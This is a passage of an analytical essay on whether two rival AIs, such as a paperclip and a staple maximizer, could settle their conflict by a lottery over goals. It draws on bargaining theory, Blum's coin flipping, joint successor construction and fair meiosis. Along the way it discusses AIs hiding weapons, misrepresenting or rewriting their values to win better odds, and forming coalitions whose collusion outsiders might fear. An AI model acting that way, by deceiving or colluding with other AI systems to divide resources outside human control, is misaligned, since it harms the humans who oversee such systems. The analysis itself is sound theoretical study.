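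The simplest case is dividing a dollar. If both AIs value money in proportion to the amount, unequal weights give the whole dollar to one of them, and equal weights leave the merged agent indifferent among all divisions. Drawing the weights at random can give each AI any expected share that they agree on.

On a curved frontier the weights can do the work without a draw. If both AIs value a share x at √x and the first has weight w, where the weights add up to 1, the sum is greatest when the first AI's share is

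w² / (w² + (1 − w)²)

Equal weights give an even split, worth 0.71 to each AI. A weight of 0.6 gives the first AI about 69%, so the AIs can reach any division by choosing w. Drawing the weights at random would be a mistake in this case, because a coin toss between weights of 0.25 and 0.75 would leave each AI with either 10% or 90% of the resources, which is worth only 0.63 on average. A frontier can have both curved and straight stretches, and AIs should randomize only over the straight ones.

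Whichever weights the lottery picks, the finished agent maximizes an ordinary utility function and is rational by the standard definition. This weakens Dai's conclusion. His example shows that the AIs may be unable to agree on any one utility function in advance, but not that the agent they build has to be irrational.

### Is it rational to prefer the coin?

Before the draw, though, the two AIs as a pair prefer the coin toss to either goal for certain, which no individual who maximizes expected utility can do. This preference violates the independence axiom, under which mixing two prospects with the same chance of a third never changes which one is better. Suppose the pair thinks paperclips for certain are at least as good as staples for certain. Mixing each with an even chance of paperclips leaves the first as paperclips for certain and turns the second into the coin toss. By independence,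 paperclips for certain must be at least as good as the coin toss.

The economist Peter Diamond raised this difficulty against Harsanyi in 1967. *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* (Epstein and Segal, 1992) describes a version in which a government has one indivisible good and two identical citizens, A and B. It can give the good to A or toss a fair coin for it. Total utility is the same either way, so by Harsanyi's theorem the government should be indifferent. Diamond thought it should toss the coin, to give B a "fair shake". The economist Mark Machina later made a similar point about a mother who has one present for two children and would rather draw lots than simply hand it to one of them.

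Harsanyi replied that a society should meet the same standards of rationality as a person. Sen answered that the example is a test of what those standards are. Harsanyi also argued that a coin toss is unnecessary because a natural lottery has already taken place, in which A and B might have been born in each other's place. Epstein and Segal accept that a natural lottery can be as good as an artificial one. But they call for a draw only when society ranks the two outcomes equally, and society may not rank them equally once it has taken the natural lottery into account.

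Neither reply would persuade the staple AI, because it isn't asking for fairness. It would have a 0.30 chance of success in a war and none under the weighted-sum merger. It won't give up that chance just because its goal might have been the easier one. So even if Harsanyi was right about ethics, both AIs would agree to merge only if the merger used the coin.

Concern for equality also takes two forms, ex ante and ex post, and only the first favours the coin, because a fair draw equalises chances but not outcomes. Mongin and Pivato describe a pair of gambles in which a fair coin decides who does well.

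| | Loser's utility | Winner's utility | Each expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| First gamble | 9 | 81 | 45 |
| Second gamble | 25 | 64 | 44.5 |

One rule favours equal outcomes by adding up the square roots of utilities after the toss. It scores the first gamble at 3 + 9 = 12 and the second at 5 + 8 = 13, so it picks the second, although both people prefer the first. Two AIs bargaining before a draw would have no reason to adopt such a rule.

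### Tossing the coin again

A group that prefers a coin toss to either outcome seems to have a further problem. Once the coin lands on paperclips, the group again faces a choice between paperclips for certain and a coin toss. If it preferred the toss before, it should prefer it now, and it will keep tossing forever.

Epstein and Segal answer that the group's preferences after the toss should depend on the toss having happened. In their example, two people share one indivisible unit of health, worth 10 to whoever gets it, and two units of money. One unit of money is worth 2 to either person and two units are worth 3. The group wants to maximize the product of their expected utilities, so its best plan is to toss a coin for the health and give each person one unit of money. The winner then has a utility of 12 and the loser has 2, so each expects 7 before the toss, for a product of 49.

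If the group ignores the toss once the winner has the health, it compares 12 × 2 = 24 with 10 × 3 = 30 and gives the loser both units of money. Both people could have foreseen this and would each have expected only 6.5 at the start, so ignoring the toss makes both worse off. Epstein and Segal show how to update the group's function to count the chance the loser had, so that the group keeps to the original plan.

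They also prove a replacement for Harsanyi's theorem. They drop the independence axiom for the group and assume instead that if the group ranks two options equally but individuals disagree about them, an even chance of each is strictly better than either. They further assume that when the group ranks two options equally, a lottery giving one a two-thirds chance and the other a one-third chance is as good as the reverse, and likewise for any other odds. These assumptions, together with the Pareto principle and a technical condition, imply that the group maximizes a quadratic function of the individuals' expected utilities. For two people, the product of their expected utilities is one such function.

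The researcher Scott Garrabrant reached nearly the same result in his work on geometric rationality, which *unpacking geometric rationality* restates step by step. In the simplest form, a group ranks its options by the geometric mean of its members' expected utilities, which for two AIs with equal weight is the square root of the product. In the paperclip example, pursuing either goal for certain scores 0, war scores 0.30 and the coin scores √(0.45 × 0.44), or about 0.445, so the coin ranks highest.

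Garrabrant defends the violation of independence with an example. Alice wants to move to Atlanta and Bob wants to move to Boston. Bob may also get a job offer in California, which would suit him far better than either city. Suppose their utilities are as follows.

| | Atlanta | Boston | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bob | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 |

Without California, Boston has the higher product (0.30 against 0.20), so they would move there. Now suppose the California offer has an 80% chance of coming, and they must choose a fallback. With Atlanta as the fallback, Alice expects 0.6 and Bob expects 0.84, for a product of about 0.50. With Boston, they expect 0.5 and 0.92, for a product of 0.46. So they choose Atlanta, even though the only change is that both options now come with the same chance of California. Bob gains so much from that chance that the higher product now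 comes from the fallback Alice prefers.

The standard defence of the axioms is the money pump. *Money-Pump Arguments* describes this as a series of choices, all foreseen from the start, in which someone who breaks an axiom would pay for something they could have had for free. Here, a trader waits until the offer falls through and then asks Alice and Bob for a penny to switch from Atlanta to Boston. If they considered the matter afresh, they would pay, although they could have planned on Boston for nothing. Garrabrant answers that they would refuse, because they still count the 80% chance Bob had. Epstein and Segal's group sticks to its plan for the same reason.

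Critics also reply that Bob should pay Alice to accept Boston, which could leave both better off. Garrabrant agrees that he should if they can arrange it, and limits the argument to cases where they can't compensate each other efficiently. Dai's example is a pure case of this kind, since the staple AI has no use for any compensation the paperclip AI could offer. Another reply is to describe the outcomes more fully, so that "Atlanta after Bob's offer fell through" and "Atlanta with no offer in prospect" count as different outcomes with different utilities. This preserves the axiom but leaves it with little content, because redescribing the outcomes could make almost any pattern of choices consistent with it.

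The best reply, at least for mergers, is that a couple's decision procedure is a contract, not a preference. Alice and Bob each obey the axioms, and their rule resembles the solution to bargaining problems that John Nash proposed in 1950. Similarly, each AI in Dai's example maximizes its own expected utility when it accepts the coin flip, and the agent they build afterwards maximizes its own. Only the pair violates independence, and the pair is an agent only if we choose to treat it as one. Garrabrant's position matters more if the AIs need a merged agent to act for a long time before they settle its goal. That agent would have to keep track of the chances each side has already had, or it would behave like the forgetful group.

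### Equal odds or odds that match power

Dai wrote that an AI should agree to merge only if it gets close to a 50% chance of success. That is too strong as a general rule, since an AI gains from any draw that is better for it than war. In the paperclip example, the paperclip AI gains if its chance of winning the draw is above 33.3%, and the staple AI gains if that chance is below 65.9%, so any chance in between is acceptable to both.

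The range moves when the AIs are not equally strong. Return to Powell's model, with a prize that the winner of a draw gets whole. If q is A's chance of winning the draw, both sides prefer the draw to war when q is between

p(1 − d) and p + d(1 − p)

Odds that match A's chance of winning a war (q = p) always fall inside this range, but equal odds may not. The table shows a case in which A would win a war with probability 0.8 and the war would destroy 30% of the prize.

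| Rule | A expects | B expects | A's gain over war | B's gain over war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War | 0.56 | 0.14 | – | – |
| Equal odds | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.06 | 0.36 |
| Odds that match power | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Equal gains over war | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

A would refuse equal odds here. Matching power is acceptable to both, but it gives A four fifths of what they save by not fighting. The last row divides that saving equally, which is what Nash's solution recommends in this case. The odds it gives A are

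q = (1 − d)p + d/2

A's chance of winning the lottery is a weighted average of one half and its chance of winning a war, with more weight on one half the more destructive the war would be. The odds would match the two sides' relative power if the war destroyed almost nothing, and would be equal regardless of who is stronger if it destroyed everything.

By a similar calculation, the stronger side would accept equal odds if war destroyed at least a fraction 1 − 1/(2p) of the prize, where p is its chance of winning. That is about 17% when p is 0.6 and 37.5% when p is 0.8. If war would destroy more than half the prize, even a side that was certain to win would do better with a fair coin.

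The moral case for equal odds is that they treat people with equal claims equally. In 1841, crewmen on an overloaded longboat threw passengers into the sea after a shipwreck, and a seaman called Holmes was tried for it. According to Epstein and Segal, the judge said that the crew should have chosen the victims by lot, because that puts people with equal rights on an equal footing and guards against partiality. It's less clear that a paperclip maximizer and a staple maximizer have equal claims on the universe, or any claims at all. Giving each agent equal odds also requires an agreed way to count agents, since otherwise an AI that could copy itself could get extra tickets.

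Odds that depend on power have a different drawback. They reward each side for becoming more dangerous before the draw. In the equal-gains formula with d at 0.3, an AI that raises its chance of winning a war by 10 percentage points raises its chance of winning the draw by 7. Both sides might spend heavily on weapons that neither ever uses. They could avoid some of this waste by bargaining early, based on how strong each could become.

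They also have to agree on p. If each AI believes it would win a war with probability 0.8, their expected shares from fighting add up to 1.6(1 − d), so no draw can satisfy both unless war would destroy at least 37.5% of the prize. Powell notes that each side may have private information about its strength and a reason to misrepresent it.

Equal odds would be easier to agree on before either AI knew how strong it would be. If each were equally likely to become the stronger one, it would expect a 0.5 chance of winning under either equal odds or odds that match power, and equal odds would remove the reason to arm. But whichever AI turned out stronger would then have a reason to break the agreement.

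## Keeping a goal lottery fair and binding

The paperclip and staple AIs gain from a coin toss only if neither can rig it and the loser accepts the result. Selection on unlinked genes tends to suppress a harmful driver without anyone planning it, but two AIs would have to design safeguards.

### Tossing a coin with someone you distrust

Blum (1981), in *Coin Flipping by Telephone*, imagines a divorced couple, Alice and Bob, who live in different cities and want to toss a coin over the phone to decide who gets their car. If Alice tosses it and reports that Bob lost, he has no reason to believe her. In Blum's solution, Alice commits to a hidden bit (0 or 1) by sending Bob the equivalent of a sealed envelope. Bob then announces his own bit, Alice opens the envelope, and the result depends on whether the bits match.

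The toss is fair as long as Alice or Bob picks at random. If Alice's bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and Bob says 1 with probability b, the bits match with probability ½b + ½(1 − b), which is ½ whatever b is. This works only if Bob can't see Alice's bit before he announces his own and Alice can't change hers afterwards.

Blum used arithmetic in place of the envelope. Bob multiplies two large prime numbers of a certain kind and gives Alice the product, n. Alice picks a number, squares it, divides the square by n and sends Bob the remainder. Four different numbers give that remainder. Each has an easily calculated sign, which is +1 for two of them and −1 for the other two. Bob has to guess the sign of Alice's number.

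Suppose n is 21 and Alice picks 5. Her number squared is 25, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 21, so she sends 4. The numbers 2, 16 and 19 would have given the same remainder. The sign of 5 and 16 is +1 and the sign of 2 and 19 is −1, so Bob learns nothing about the sign from the 4, however much computing power he has.

Alice could cheat by waiting for Bob's guess and then claiming that she had picked 2, but only if she can factor n. The difference between two such numbers with opposite signs always shares a prime factor with n, as 5 − 2 = 3 does with 21. Alice has to test n before they start, because Bob could otherwise choose one for which all four numbers have the same sign.

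### Whether the envelope can be broken

A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Blum's depends on the difficulty of factoring. He used 160-digit products, and thought that a thousand of the best computers of 1980 could not factor one in five years. Researchers factored a number of that size in 2003. Ordinary computers still cannot factor much longer numbers, but a large quantum computer could.

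Cryptographers have since shown that any one-way function is enough to make such an envelope. However, Quanta Magazine reported in 2022 that nobody had proved that one-way functions exist. They can't exist if P = NP, that is, if every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.

In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that a related conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, is false. It concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula built from clauses of three variables can be made true. The hypothesis was that for some constant c above 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps for n variables. The new algorithm's running time is roughly 2 to the power of

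n × log log n / √(log n)

multiplied by a constant in the exponent. This eventually grows more slowly than 2^(cn) for any c, but still much faster than any polynomial, such as n² or n¹⁰. A one-way function only has to resist algorithms that run in polynomial time, so the refutation doesn't rule one out.

The computer scientist Lance Fortnow (2026) also points out in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that the algorithm gives nothing new for many other hard problems, because rewriting them as 3-SAT adds too many variables. The same obstacle should protect most one-way functions, since a formula for reversing one needs a variable for roughly every step of the computation.

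The savings would also appear only for very large formulas. If the unknown constant were 1 and the logarithms were base 2, the exponent would drop below n only for formulas with more than 65,536 variables, and would reach half of n at about 10⁷⁷ variables. In *Another Step Towards Optiland*, Fortnow (2026) expects that the algorithm will never beat existing solvers in practice, and notes that P versus NP remains open.

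The refutation has had some effect on codes based on lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers developed these codes to resist quantum computers. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, mentions new attacks on structured lattices that use the refutation and run in slightly less than exponential time. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), which ChatGPT wrote with prompting from the cryptographer Nigel Smart, derives one such attack but finds that it would help only on astronomically large problems. The CIRG statement is mainly about a separate quantum attack found by Anthropic, which for now needs far more computation than older attacks on the codes in use. Anthropic found no improved attack on unstructured lattices.

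A code also doesn't have to hold as long for a coin toss as for a secret message. To cheat, Alice has to break Blum's envelope before she opens it, so if Bob gives her a minute to open it, she has only a minute to break it. The greater danger is that one AI knows an attack that the other doesn't. AI models found the refutation, and an AI that found a fast way to factor could keep it secret and win every toss without leaving a trace. CIRG recommends combining codes that rest on different mathematical foundations, and two AIs could do the same with their envelopes.

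### Quitting after seeing the result

Once Bob has announced his bit, Alice knows the result but he doesn't, so she can hang up if she has lost. Blum's remedy is for both to sign their messages, so that a judge, which could be a computer, can force them to finish any toss that one of them abandons. Two AIs on the brink of war would have no such judge.

If hanging up cancelled the merger, the toss would be unfair. Suppose the paperclip AI learns the result first and the staple AI always accepts it. The paperclip AI merges if it wins and goes to war if it loses, so with the chances of success used earlier, it expects ½ × 0.90 + ½ × 0.30 = 0.60. The staple AI gets nothing if it loses the toss and a war if it wins, so it expects only ½ × 0.30 = 0.15. It would refuse to play, because it could expect 0.30 by going to war at the start.

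They could agree instead that whoever quits loses. Alice then gains nothing by hanging up, provided she honours the forfeit and they agree about who quit. Blum foresaw disputes about who quit, since either party could claim that the other's message never arrived.

A cleverer exchange of messages can't remove the advantage of quitting entirely. Cleve (1986), in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips*, considered two computers that exchange messages for r rounds and then each produce a bit. An honest computer must produce a bit even if the other one quits. Cleve proved that if the two bits always agree when both computers are honest, then one of the computers has a way of cheating that shifts the odds of the other's bit by at least

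1 / (8r + 2)

This is 10 percentage points with one round, 1.2 with ten and about 0.12 with a hundred. No form of cryptography gets round it.

The proof uses the backup bit that each computer would produce if the other quit at a given moment. Before any messages, the two backup bits are independent, so if both are fair they agree half the time. By the end they always agree. There are 2r steps in between, so the chance of agreement must rise by at least 1/(4r) at some step. A cheating computer can exploit that rise by working out its own backup bit and then, depending on its value, quitting either at once or a round later.

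The cheat may not be able to choose which way the odds shift. If quitting counts as losing, a shift can only hurt the AI that quits. Cleve's limit matters more for a draw over many possible weightings of two goals, where no result is the obvious penalty for quitting. Even there, the bias can be small. In Cleve's own protocol, the computers toss r coins one after another and take the majority. Quitting changes the balance by about one coin, which affects the result only if the other coins are nearly tied, so the bias is of order 1/√r. Later protocols achieved a bias of order 1/r. The paperclip and staple AIs would each accept any odds between about one third and two thirds, so they would still accept a draw with a bias of a tenth of a percentage point.

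### Why states do not toss coins

Fearon and Powell treat war as a costly lottery. Drawing lots with the same odds would leave the prize undamaged, so it seems strange that states don't do this.

A fair lottery is not binding if the loser gains by ignoring the result. Suppose two equally strong states toss a fair coin for a territory worth 1, and a war would destroy 30% of its value. The loser gets nothing if it accepts the result but still expects 0.35 from a war, so it does better by fighting. The winner knows this, so the toss doesn't settle the dispute. The AI researcher Richard Ngo similarly objects that if AIs toss a coin to decide whose goal to pursue, the loser has a strong incentive to renege.

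A war can settle a dispute over territory because it usually leaves the loser unable to go on fighting. An even division can also settle it, as long as neither side becomes much stronger, because each side's share of 0.5 is more than it would expect from a war. The loser of a coin toss for an indivisible prize gets nothing and can still fight, which is why Powell regards indivisible prizes as a problem of commitment.

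Powell traces many other wars to the same cause. If power is about to shift quickly, the rising side can't bind itself not to exploit its new strength, so the declining side may prefer to fight now. A coin toss between AIs would create such a shift if the loser had to hand over its factories and computers to the winner. The loser's best moment to fight would be just before the handover.

### Building a successor together

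Dai proposes a remedy called secure joint construction, which he credits to Tim Freeman. Two AIs agree on the design of a new one and build it in a place that both can monitor. Each checks that the new AI runs the agreed program, then hands over its resources and shuts down.

If the AIs toss a coin before building their successor, the loser can walk away. If they first build an agent that already maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities and then ask it to toss a coin, it will ignore the result. With equal weights in the paperclip example, it would pursue paperclips. The successor should therefore start with no goal, only a short routine that makes the draw and then adopts the winner's goal. The AIs should hand over everything before the routine runs, so that the loser has nothing left to fight with.

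This arrangement also deals with quitting. Each AI can give the successor a secret bit, and the successor can decide the lottery by whether the two bits match. Neither AI sees the result first, and Cleve's limit doesn't apply, because the successor acts as a neutral third party. The AIs still have to make sure the successor keeps the bits secret until both AIs have handed over their resources.

When a sceptic asked for a precise model, Dai sketched a game. Each player sends a program to a construction service, which builds a machine for each distinct program. Players can transfer their resources to a machine, which then plays a prisoner's dilemma for them. In that game, each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The machine cooperates if everyone has transferred their resources to it, and otherwise it defects. A player who expects the other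 to take part does best by taking part too, because holding back leads to mutual defection. The model shows why the AIs would use a secure construction service, but it assumes that they have one.

An AI that loses the draw might break its promise to shut down. Participants in online discussions suggested transferring resources gradually, with each step arranged so that backing out would help the other side. Hidden resources are a more serious problem. An AI that had concealed a weapons factory could lose the draw and then start the war with a better chance of winning than before. To rule this out, each AI would have to let the other search everything it has, including weapons that are valuable only while they are secret. One participant argued that an AI confident in a hidden advantage might expect to lose less from war than from such a search.

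### Agents without a readable goal

Ngo objected that Dai's proposal works only if an AI's program contains an explicit utility function. Two such functions can be added together and written into a new program, but if the AI is a neural network that nobody can interpret, there is nothing to add. Dai had earlier answered a similar point by arguing that AIs without utility functions could still negotiate and build successors whose values were a compromise. He also expected self-improving AIs to end up with explicit values, which would make them harder to manipulate and easier to coordinate with.

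A goal lottery avoids part of this difficulty. A weighted sum requires the AIs to express both goals on one scale, but a draw between two whole goals only has to select one of two networks and run it. Each AI could supply a copy of its own network without needing to understand the other's. They would have to inspect only the routine that makes the draw and loads the winner, which could be short. A draw over weightings of the two goals would lose this advantage. Even in a draw between whole goals, each AI would be taking a risk on what the other's network might do. A paperclip maximizer that loses to a staple maximizer just gets no paperclips, but an AI with more complicated goals might find some winners worse than a war.

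Dai worries that AIs with explicit utility functions could form powerful coalitions, and that other agents, including humans, would then simplify their own values before they understood what those values should be, either to join the coalitions or to defend themselves. Ngo thinks the legibility of a goal matters most, whether or not the agent maximizes a utility function. He points to companies, which merge fairly easily because they all roughly aim at shareholder value, and to royal marriages, which united countries by treating the monarchs' interests as those of the whole country. He is more optimistic than Dai, partly because few agents want their goals simplified, so they have a strong reason to coordinate against the pressure to simplify them.

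### Changing one's values to get better odds

An AI can also cheat before the merger by changing what it wants. In Ngo's example, two agents are bargaining over cake, and one says it should get more because it gets very angry without cake. This may be a lie, but secure joint construction lets the agent replace itself with a version that really does get angry, and the process then seems to prove that it was always like that.

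The same trick can improve an AI's odds in a lottery. Suppose A and B are equally strong AIs, and a war between them would destroy 30% of a prize worth 1. Each expects 0.35 from war, and if they set the odds so that both gain equally over war, each has a 50% chance of winning the draw. If B then alters itself to value a damaged prize as much as an intact one, it expects 0.5 from war. The two now expect 0.85 between them, so the draw's total gain over war is only 0.15. Splitting that gain equally gives B a 57.5% chance and A a 42.5% chance.

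By B's old standards, the change does no harm unless there is a war, because the winner of the draw gets an intact prize and B would use it just as before. If A makes the same change, the odds return to 50%, but both AIs now expect as much from war as from the draw. The smallest disagreement could then start a war that both would have wanted to avoid before they changed.

Dai accepted that a merger therefore can't rely on the utility functions the AIs report, or even on those they verifiably have at the time. The AIs would have to work out each other's original values, perhaps from records of how each was trained. He thought a superintelligent AI could probably make a good guess at another's values from its history and simulations, which would make lying much less of a problem.

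Ngo doubted this because an AI's ability to deceive should grow along with its rival's ability to detect deception, so two equally intelligent AIs may not be able to tell what the other really values. How an AI behaved when it was less capable isn't conclusive evidence either, since a sincere change of values can look the same as getting better at hiding bad ones. He added that if the AIs could discover each other's real values in this way, they would hardly need joint construction.

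Dai's suggestion looks more workable for AIs whose developers kept detailed training records that the AIs could not alter than for AIs that have rewritten themselves many times. Another participant in the discussion suggested that AIs might develop a way to open their internals to inspection on condition that the other side does the same. Inspection would expose a false report, but an AI that had already changed its values would pass. The AIs could remove the incentive to change their values by committing to fixed odds before either had a chance to do so, though they would need a way to make that commitment binding.

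## Whether fair meiosis is a precedent for goal lotteries

Several writers have taken lessons from fair meiosis for politics and machine learning, but nobody seems to have published a comparison of it with a goal lottery. AI researcher Beren Millidge comes fairly close in his December 2025 keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop. He discusses AIs that merge instead of trading, and asks whether something like Rawls's veil of ignorance could govern how many AIs share resources, but never mentions meiosis. The comparison therefore has no critics yet, and its premises need checking one at a time.

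### The case for the precedent

Two alleles in a heterozygote compete for a place in each gamete that only one can fill, and a fair draw aligns their interests with the organism's. The paperclip AI and the staple AI also compete for a universe that can satisfy only one of them. Both do better with an even chance than with a war, and until the draw each gains from keeping the universe intact.

Fair meiosis has also lasted for hundreds of millions of years among genes, which have no foresight and no way to make agreements. Okasha thinks cohesive organisms arguably could not exist without it. Elmore (2025), in *Genes did misalignment first*, argues that lineages of complex organisms die out once they lose meiosis. Asexual species tend to be recent and to have sexual relatives, as we would expect if asexual lineages kept appearing and dying out. This pattern is better evidence for the benefits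 of sex than for those of fair draws, because an asexual lineage also loses the shuffling of genes between individuals, and Elmore's explanation relies on that shuffling. Still, if genes can sustain such an arrangement, AIs that can plan ahead and inspect each other might find it easier.

One step in this argument is weak even in biology. *The veil of ignorance can favour biological cooperation* suggests that animals generally cooperate more when they don't know how closely they are related to their companions. *Does kin discrimination promote cooperation?* finds that such ignorance can raise cooperation, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on how the best level of cooperation varies with relatedness. Ignorance raises cooperation if that level rises quickly at first and then levels off, and lowers it if the level rises slowly and then steeply.

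The same arithmetic applies to two AIs before a draw. Suppose each can use its own resources to enlarge the prize, and the effort worth making depends on its chance p of winning. If both know the result in advance, the winner makes an effort of 1 and the loser makes none. If neither knows, each chooses its effort based on a one-half chance of winning.

| Best effort for a chance p of winning | Total effort if both know the result | Total effort if neither knows |
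|---|---|---|
| √p (costs rise steeply with effort) | 1 | 1.41 |
| p | 1 | 1 |
| p² (costs rise gently) | 1 | 0.5 |

So an uncertain result doesn't by itself make rivals work harder for the whole. Alleles avoid the problem because they have no resources of their own. An allele can only cause the organism to use resources it shares with its rival, so the rival shares the losses as well as the gains. Two AIs are in that position only after they have handed everything over to a common successor.

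### One draw or many

A heterozygote makes a new draw for every gamete, whereas a goal lottery is held once. A side that enters n independent fair draws for equal stakes wins an average of 50% of the total, with a standard deviation of 50/√n percentage points. For 100 draws the standard deviation is 5 points, and the side's share will fall between 40% and 60% about 96% of the time. With a single draw, its share is either 0 or 100%.

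Whether this matters depends on what the agents want. Suppose two AIs divide the resources into equal lots and toss a separate coin for each lot.

| Number of lots | Standard deviation of an AI's share | Expected value if proportional to the share (x) | Expected value with diminishing returns (√x) | Chance of getting at least 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 points | 0.5 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 5 | 22 points | 0.5 | 0.68 | 50% |
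| 10 | 16 points | 0.5 | 0.70 | 38% |
| 100 | 5 points | 0.5 | 0.71 | 3% |

An AI with diminishing returns gains when the resources are split into more separately drawn lots, and most of that gain comes from the first few. An AI that values resources in proportion to its share doesn't care how many lots there are. The AIs in Dai's example, which need 60% of the universe, do as well with five lots as with one, because one of them always wins at least three, which is exactly enough. With 100 lots, in about 94% of cases neither gets 60%. So in the example that gives the best reason for a goal lottery, imitating meiosis more closely would defeat the lottery's purpose.

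Genes can also face a single draw, however, because every new allele starts as one copy. If the number of copies it leaves follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of one, 37% of new alleles vanish in the first generation. Selection can still follow the expected number of copies because it adds up the results of many carriers. Similarly, the alleles in Okasha's one-coin organism, which puts the same allele in all of its gametes, still have aligned interests as long as other organisms toss their own coins.

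What matters is therefore the number of separate organisms or separate mergers. If 100 pairs of paperclip and staple AIs in different places each held one lottery, the paperclip goal would win roughly half of them. This is a good reply for goals that many independent agents share, but not for two AIs whose only merger settles what happens to everything within reach.

### What the winner gets and the loser keeps

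An allele that loses a draw remains in the parent, which will make more gametes, and in every other carrier. In a population of 10,000 organisms, an allele with a frequency of one half has 10,000 copies, so one lost draw hardly affects it. A goal that loses its lottery, however, may have no agent left to pursue it.

An AI could keep copies of itself elsewhere. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) notes that an AI could make perfect copies of itself without limit. But a copy with its own resources could go to war to reverse the lottery's result. Building a successor together makes the lottery binding because it leaves the loser with nothing to fight with, which also makes the loss final. A losing allele can safely live on in other bodies because it has no way to undo the draw.

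Meiosis also differs from a goal lottery in what the winner gets. An allele that gets into a gamete passes into another body, where it shares control with thousands of other genes and with an allele from the other parent. If its rival makes up half the copies in the population, it has an even chance of meeting that rival again in the new body, and then there is another draw. The winner of a goal lottery controls the merged agent and never has to enter another lottery.

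Millidge lists repeated dealings among the conditions that make cooperation worthwhile, and notes that defection is the best move in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Genes have no reputations to protect, but an allele that ruins its present body leaves fewer copies to enter later draws. A goal lottery has no later draws to restrain the winner or compensate the loser. The only substitute is for the AIs to design a successor that needs no restraint.

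### Who would police the draw

When two AIs merge, each wants its own goal to win the lottery, so the merger has no counterpart to the unlinked genes, which gain nothing from a biased draw.

The formula from Scott and West gives a rough idea of how much this matters. When distorters and suppressors arise at equal rates, average distortion is a fraction θ/(1 − θ) of what it would be without suppression, where θ is the cabal's share. If one of two AIs cheats, θ is one half and the fraction is 100%, so suppression achieves nothing on average. With one cheat among 20 AIs the fraction is about 5%, and with one among 100 it is about 1%. These figures are only suggestive, because the formula describes mutations, not bargaining. But a larger group would probably also have more ways to detect a cheat.

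Extra AIs that also held lottery tickets would still not be like unlinked genes, because they could gain by excluding others from the draw. In a fair draw among 20 AIs' goals, each goal has a 5% chance. If 11 of the AIs excluded the other nine, each of the 11 goals would have a chance of about 9%. Unlinked genes don't stand to gain in this way. AIs that don't care which goal wins but would suffer from a war would be a closer counterpart.

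A cheating AI could also win support by promising its allies a share of what it gains from rigging the lottery, whereas a driver has nothing to offer unlinked genes. *Other Cooperation Mechanisms*, an appendix to a textbook on AI safety, warns that devices such as the veil of ignorance can help groups overcome competitive pressure but could also foster dangerous collusion in AI development, so people outside a merger might have reason to hope that it fails.

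*Interactive Alignment* (2026) tested enforcement in simulated populations of agents whose preferences mutate and undergo selection, measuring success by how much the agents gave to humans. Selfish mutants soon displaced simple altruists. Altruists that also enforced their rules, for instance by restricting trade with selfish partners, lasted longer. A recursive version of enforcement lasted longest, but both versions eventually collapsed, and the recursive one collapsed more steeply once selfish agents had gained a foothold. The simulations measured generosity to humans, not honesty in a draw, but the result counts against assuming that a population of agents would police itself as reliably as a genome does.

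*Fruit of Preterition*, an essay on how natural selection can bind competing parts into one individual, suggests that two is an especially bad number of parts. In its toy model, a part of a group gains s by cheating and does r × s damage to the whole. Selection between groups can reliably remove the cheat only if the damage exceeds about 1/N, where N is the number of competing groups. If each part can wreck the whole, r is near 1, and among 10,000 groups selection can act against a cheat that gains as little as 0.01%. If power is spread over many parts, r is much smaller. The essay concludes that the more power a part has, the more intensely the others must police it.

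When two agents merge, each has a very large say. The merger also produces only one agent, so N is 1 and there is no competition between groups to remove a cheat. Any protection the lottery needs must therefore be in place before the draw.

The best reply is that much of the fairness of meiosis doesn't depend on policing. Most alleles have no means of interfering with cell division, whether or not a suppressor exists. Two AIs could likewise rely on machinery, such as sealed bits and a jointly built successor. But they would have to build it while each had a stake in the result, whereas the machinery of meiosis existed before any particular pair of rival alleles.

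### Unequal odds

Fair meiosis gives two rival alleles equal odds, but the stronger of two AIs may refuse equal odds. Martens argues that interests can align under uneven odds as long as no party controls the result. This argument suits AIs better than genes, because a goal lottery has no later generations in which a bias could eliminate the less favoured side. Odds of 70 to 30 would therefore work as well as even odds, provided that both AIs preferred them to war and neither could alter them. However, the AIs would no longer have an obvious number to agree on.

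Fair meiosis doesn't guarantee equal representation. A transposon (a mobile stretch of DNA) with one copy on each of two different chromosomes gets into three quarters of the gametes, because each draw is fair and it misses out only if it loses both. An AI that copied itself to get extra lottery tickets would be doing the same thing. *Meiosis solved the problem of gerrymandering* (Ågren, Haig and McCoy, 2022) describes selfish genetic elements, a category that includes transposons, as a dominant component of plant and animal genomes, so the genetic precedent is a warning here.

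### Attitudes to risk

Selection favours the allele with the higher expected number of copies only when different organisms' luck is independent. *Fruit of Preterition* illustrates what happens when luck is shared with the example of a tribe that must choose where to live. In a fertile garden its numbers multiply by ten in 99% of generations, but in the other 1% everyone dies. On a barren heath its numbers always grow by 10%. The average growth factor is 9.9 in the garden and 1.1 on the heath. But the tribe's chance of surviving in the garden is 37% over 100 generations and under 1% over 500, so in the long run only heath-dwellers are left.

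A lottery for everything within reach is a shared risk of this kind, so the reason for judging genes by averages doesn't apply to it. An AI that cared about its goal the way long-run selection favours survival would prefer a small guaranteed share to any lottery that might leave it with nothing.

An AI's values need not have that shape, however, and could favor a lottery more strongly than selection on genes does. The threshold AIs want a draw because half of the universe is useless to them. Selection on alleles favors neither one certain copy nor an even chance of two over the other. Meiosis involves a lottery because a gamete has room for only one allele, not because of attitudes to risk. The AIs with the best reason to hold a goal lottery therefore have values with no close counterpart in selection on genes.

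### Consent

Genes never agreed to meiosis, and it's misleading to say, even as shorthand, that rival alleles accept an equal chance. Okasha points out that neither allele at a contested locus gains from fair meiosis as such, because each would leave more copies if meiosis favoured it. The organism gains, and so do the genes elsewhere in the genome. Meiosis is therefore no evidence that rivals would choose a lottery. That evidence has to come from the bargaining arguments, in which two AIs compare a lottery with a war.

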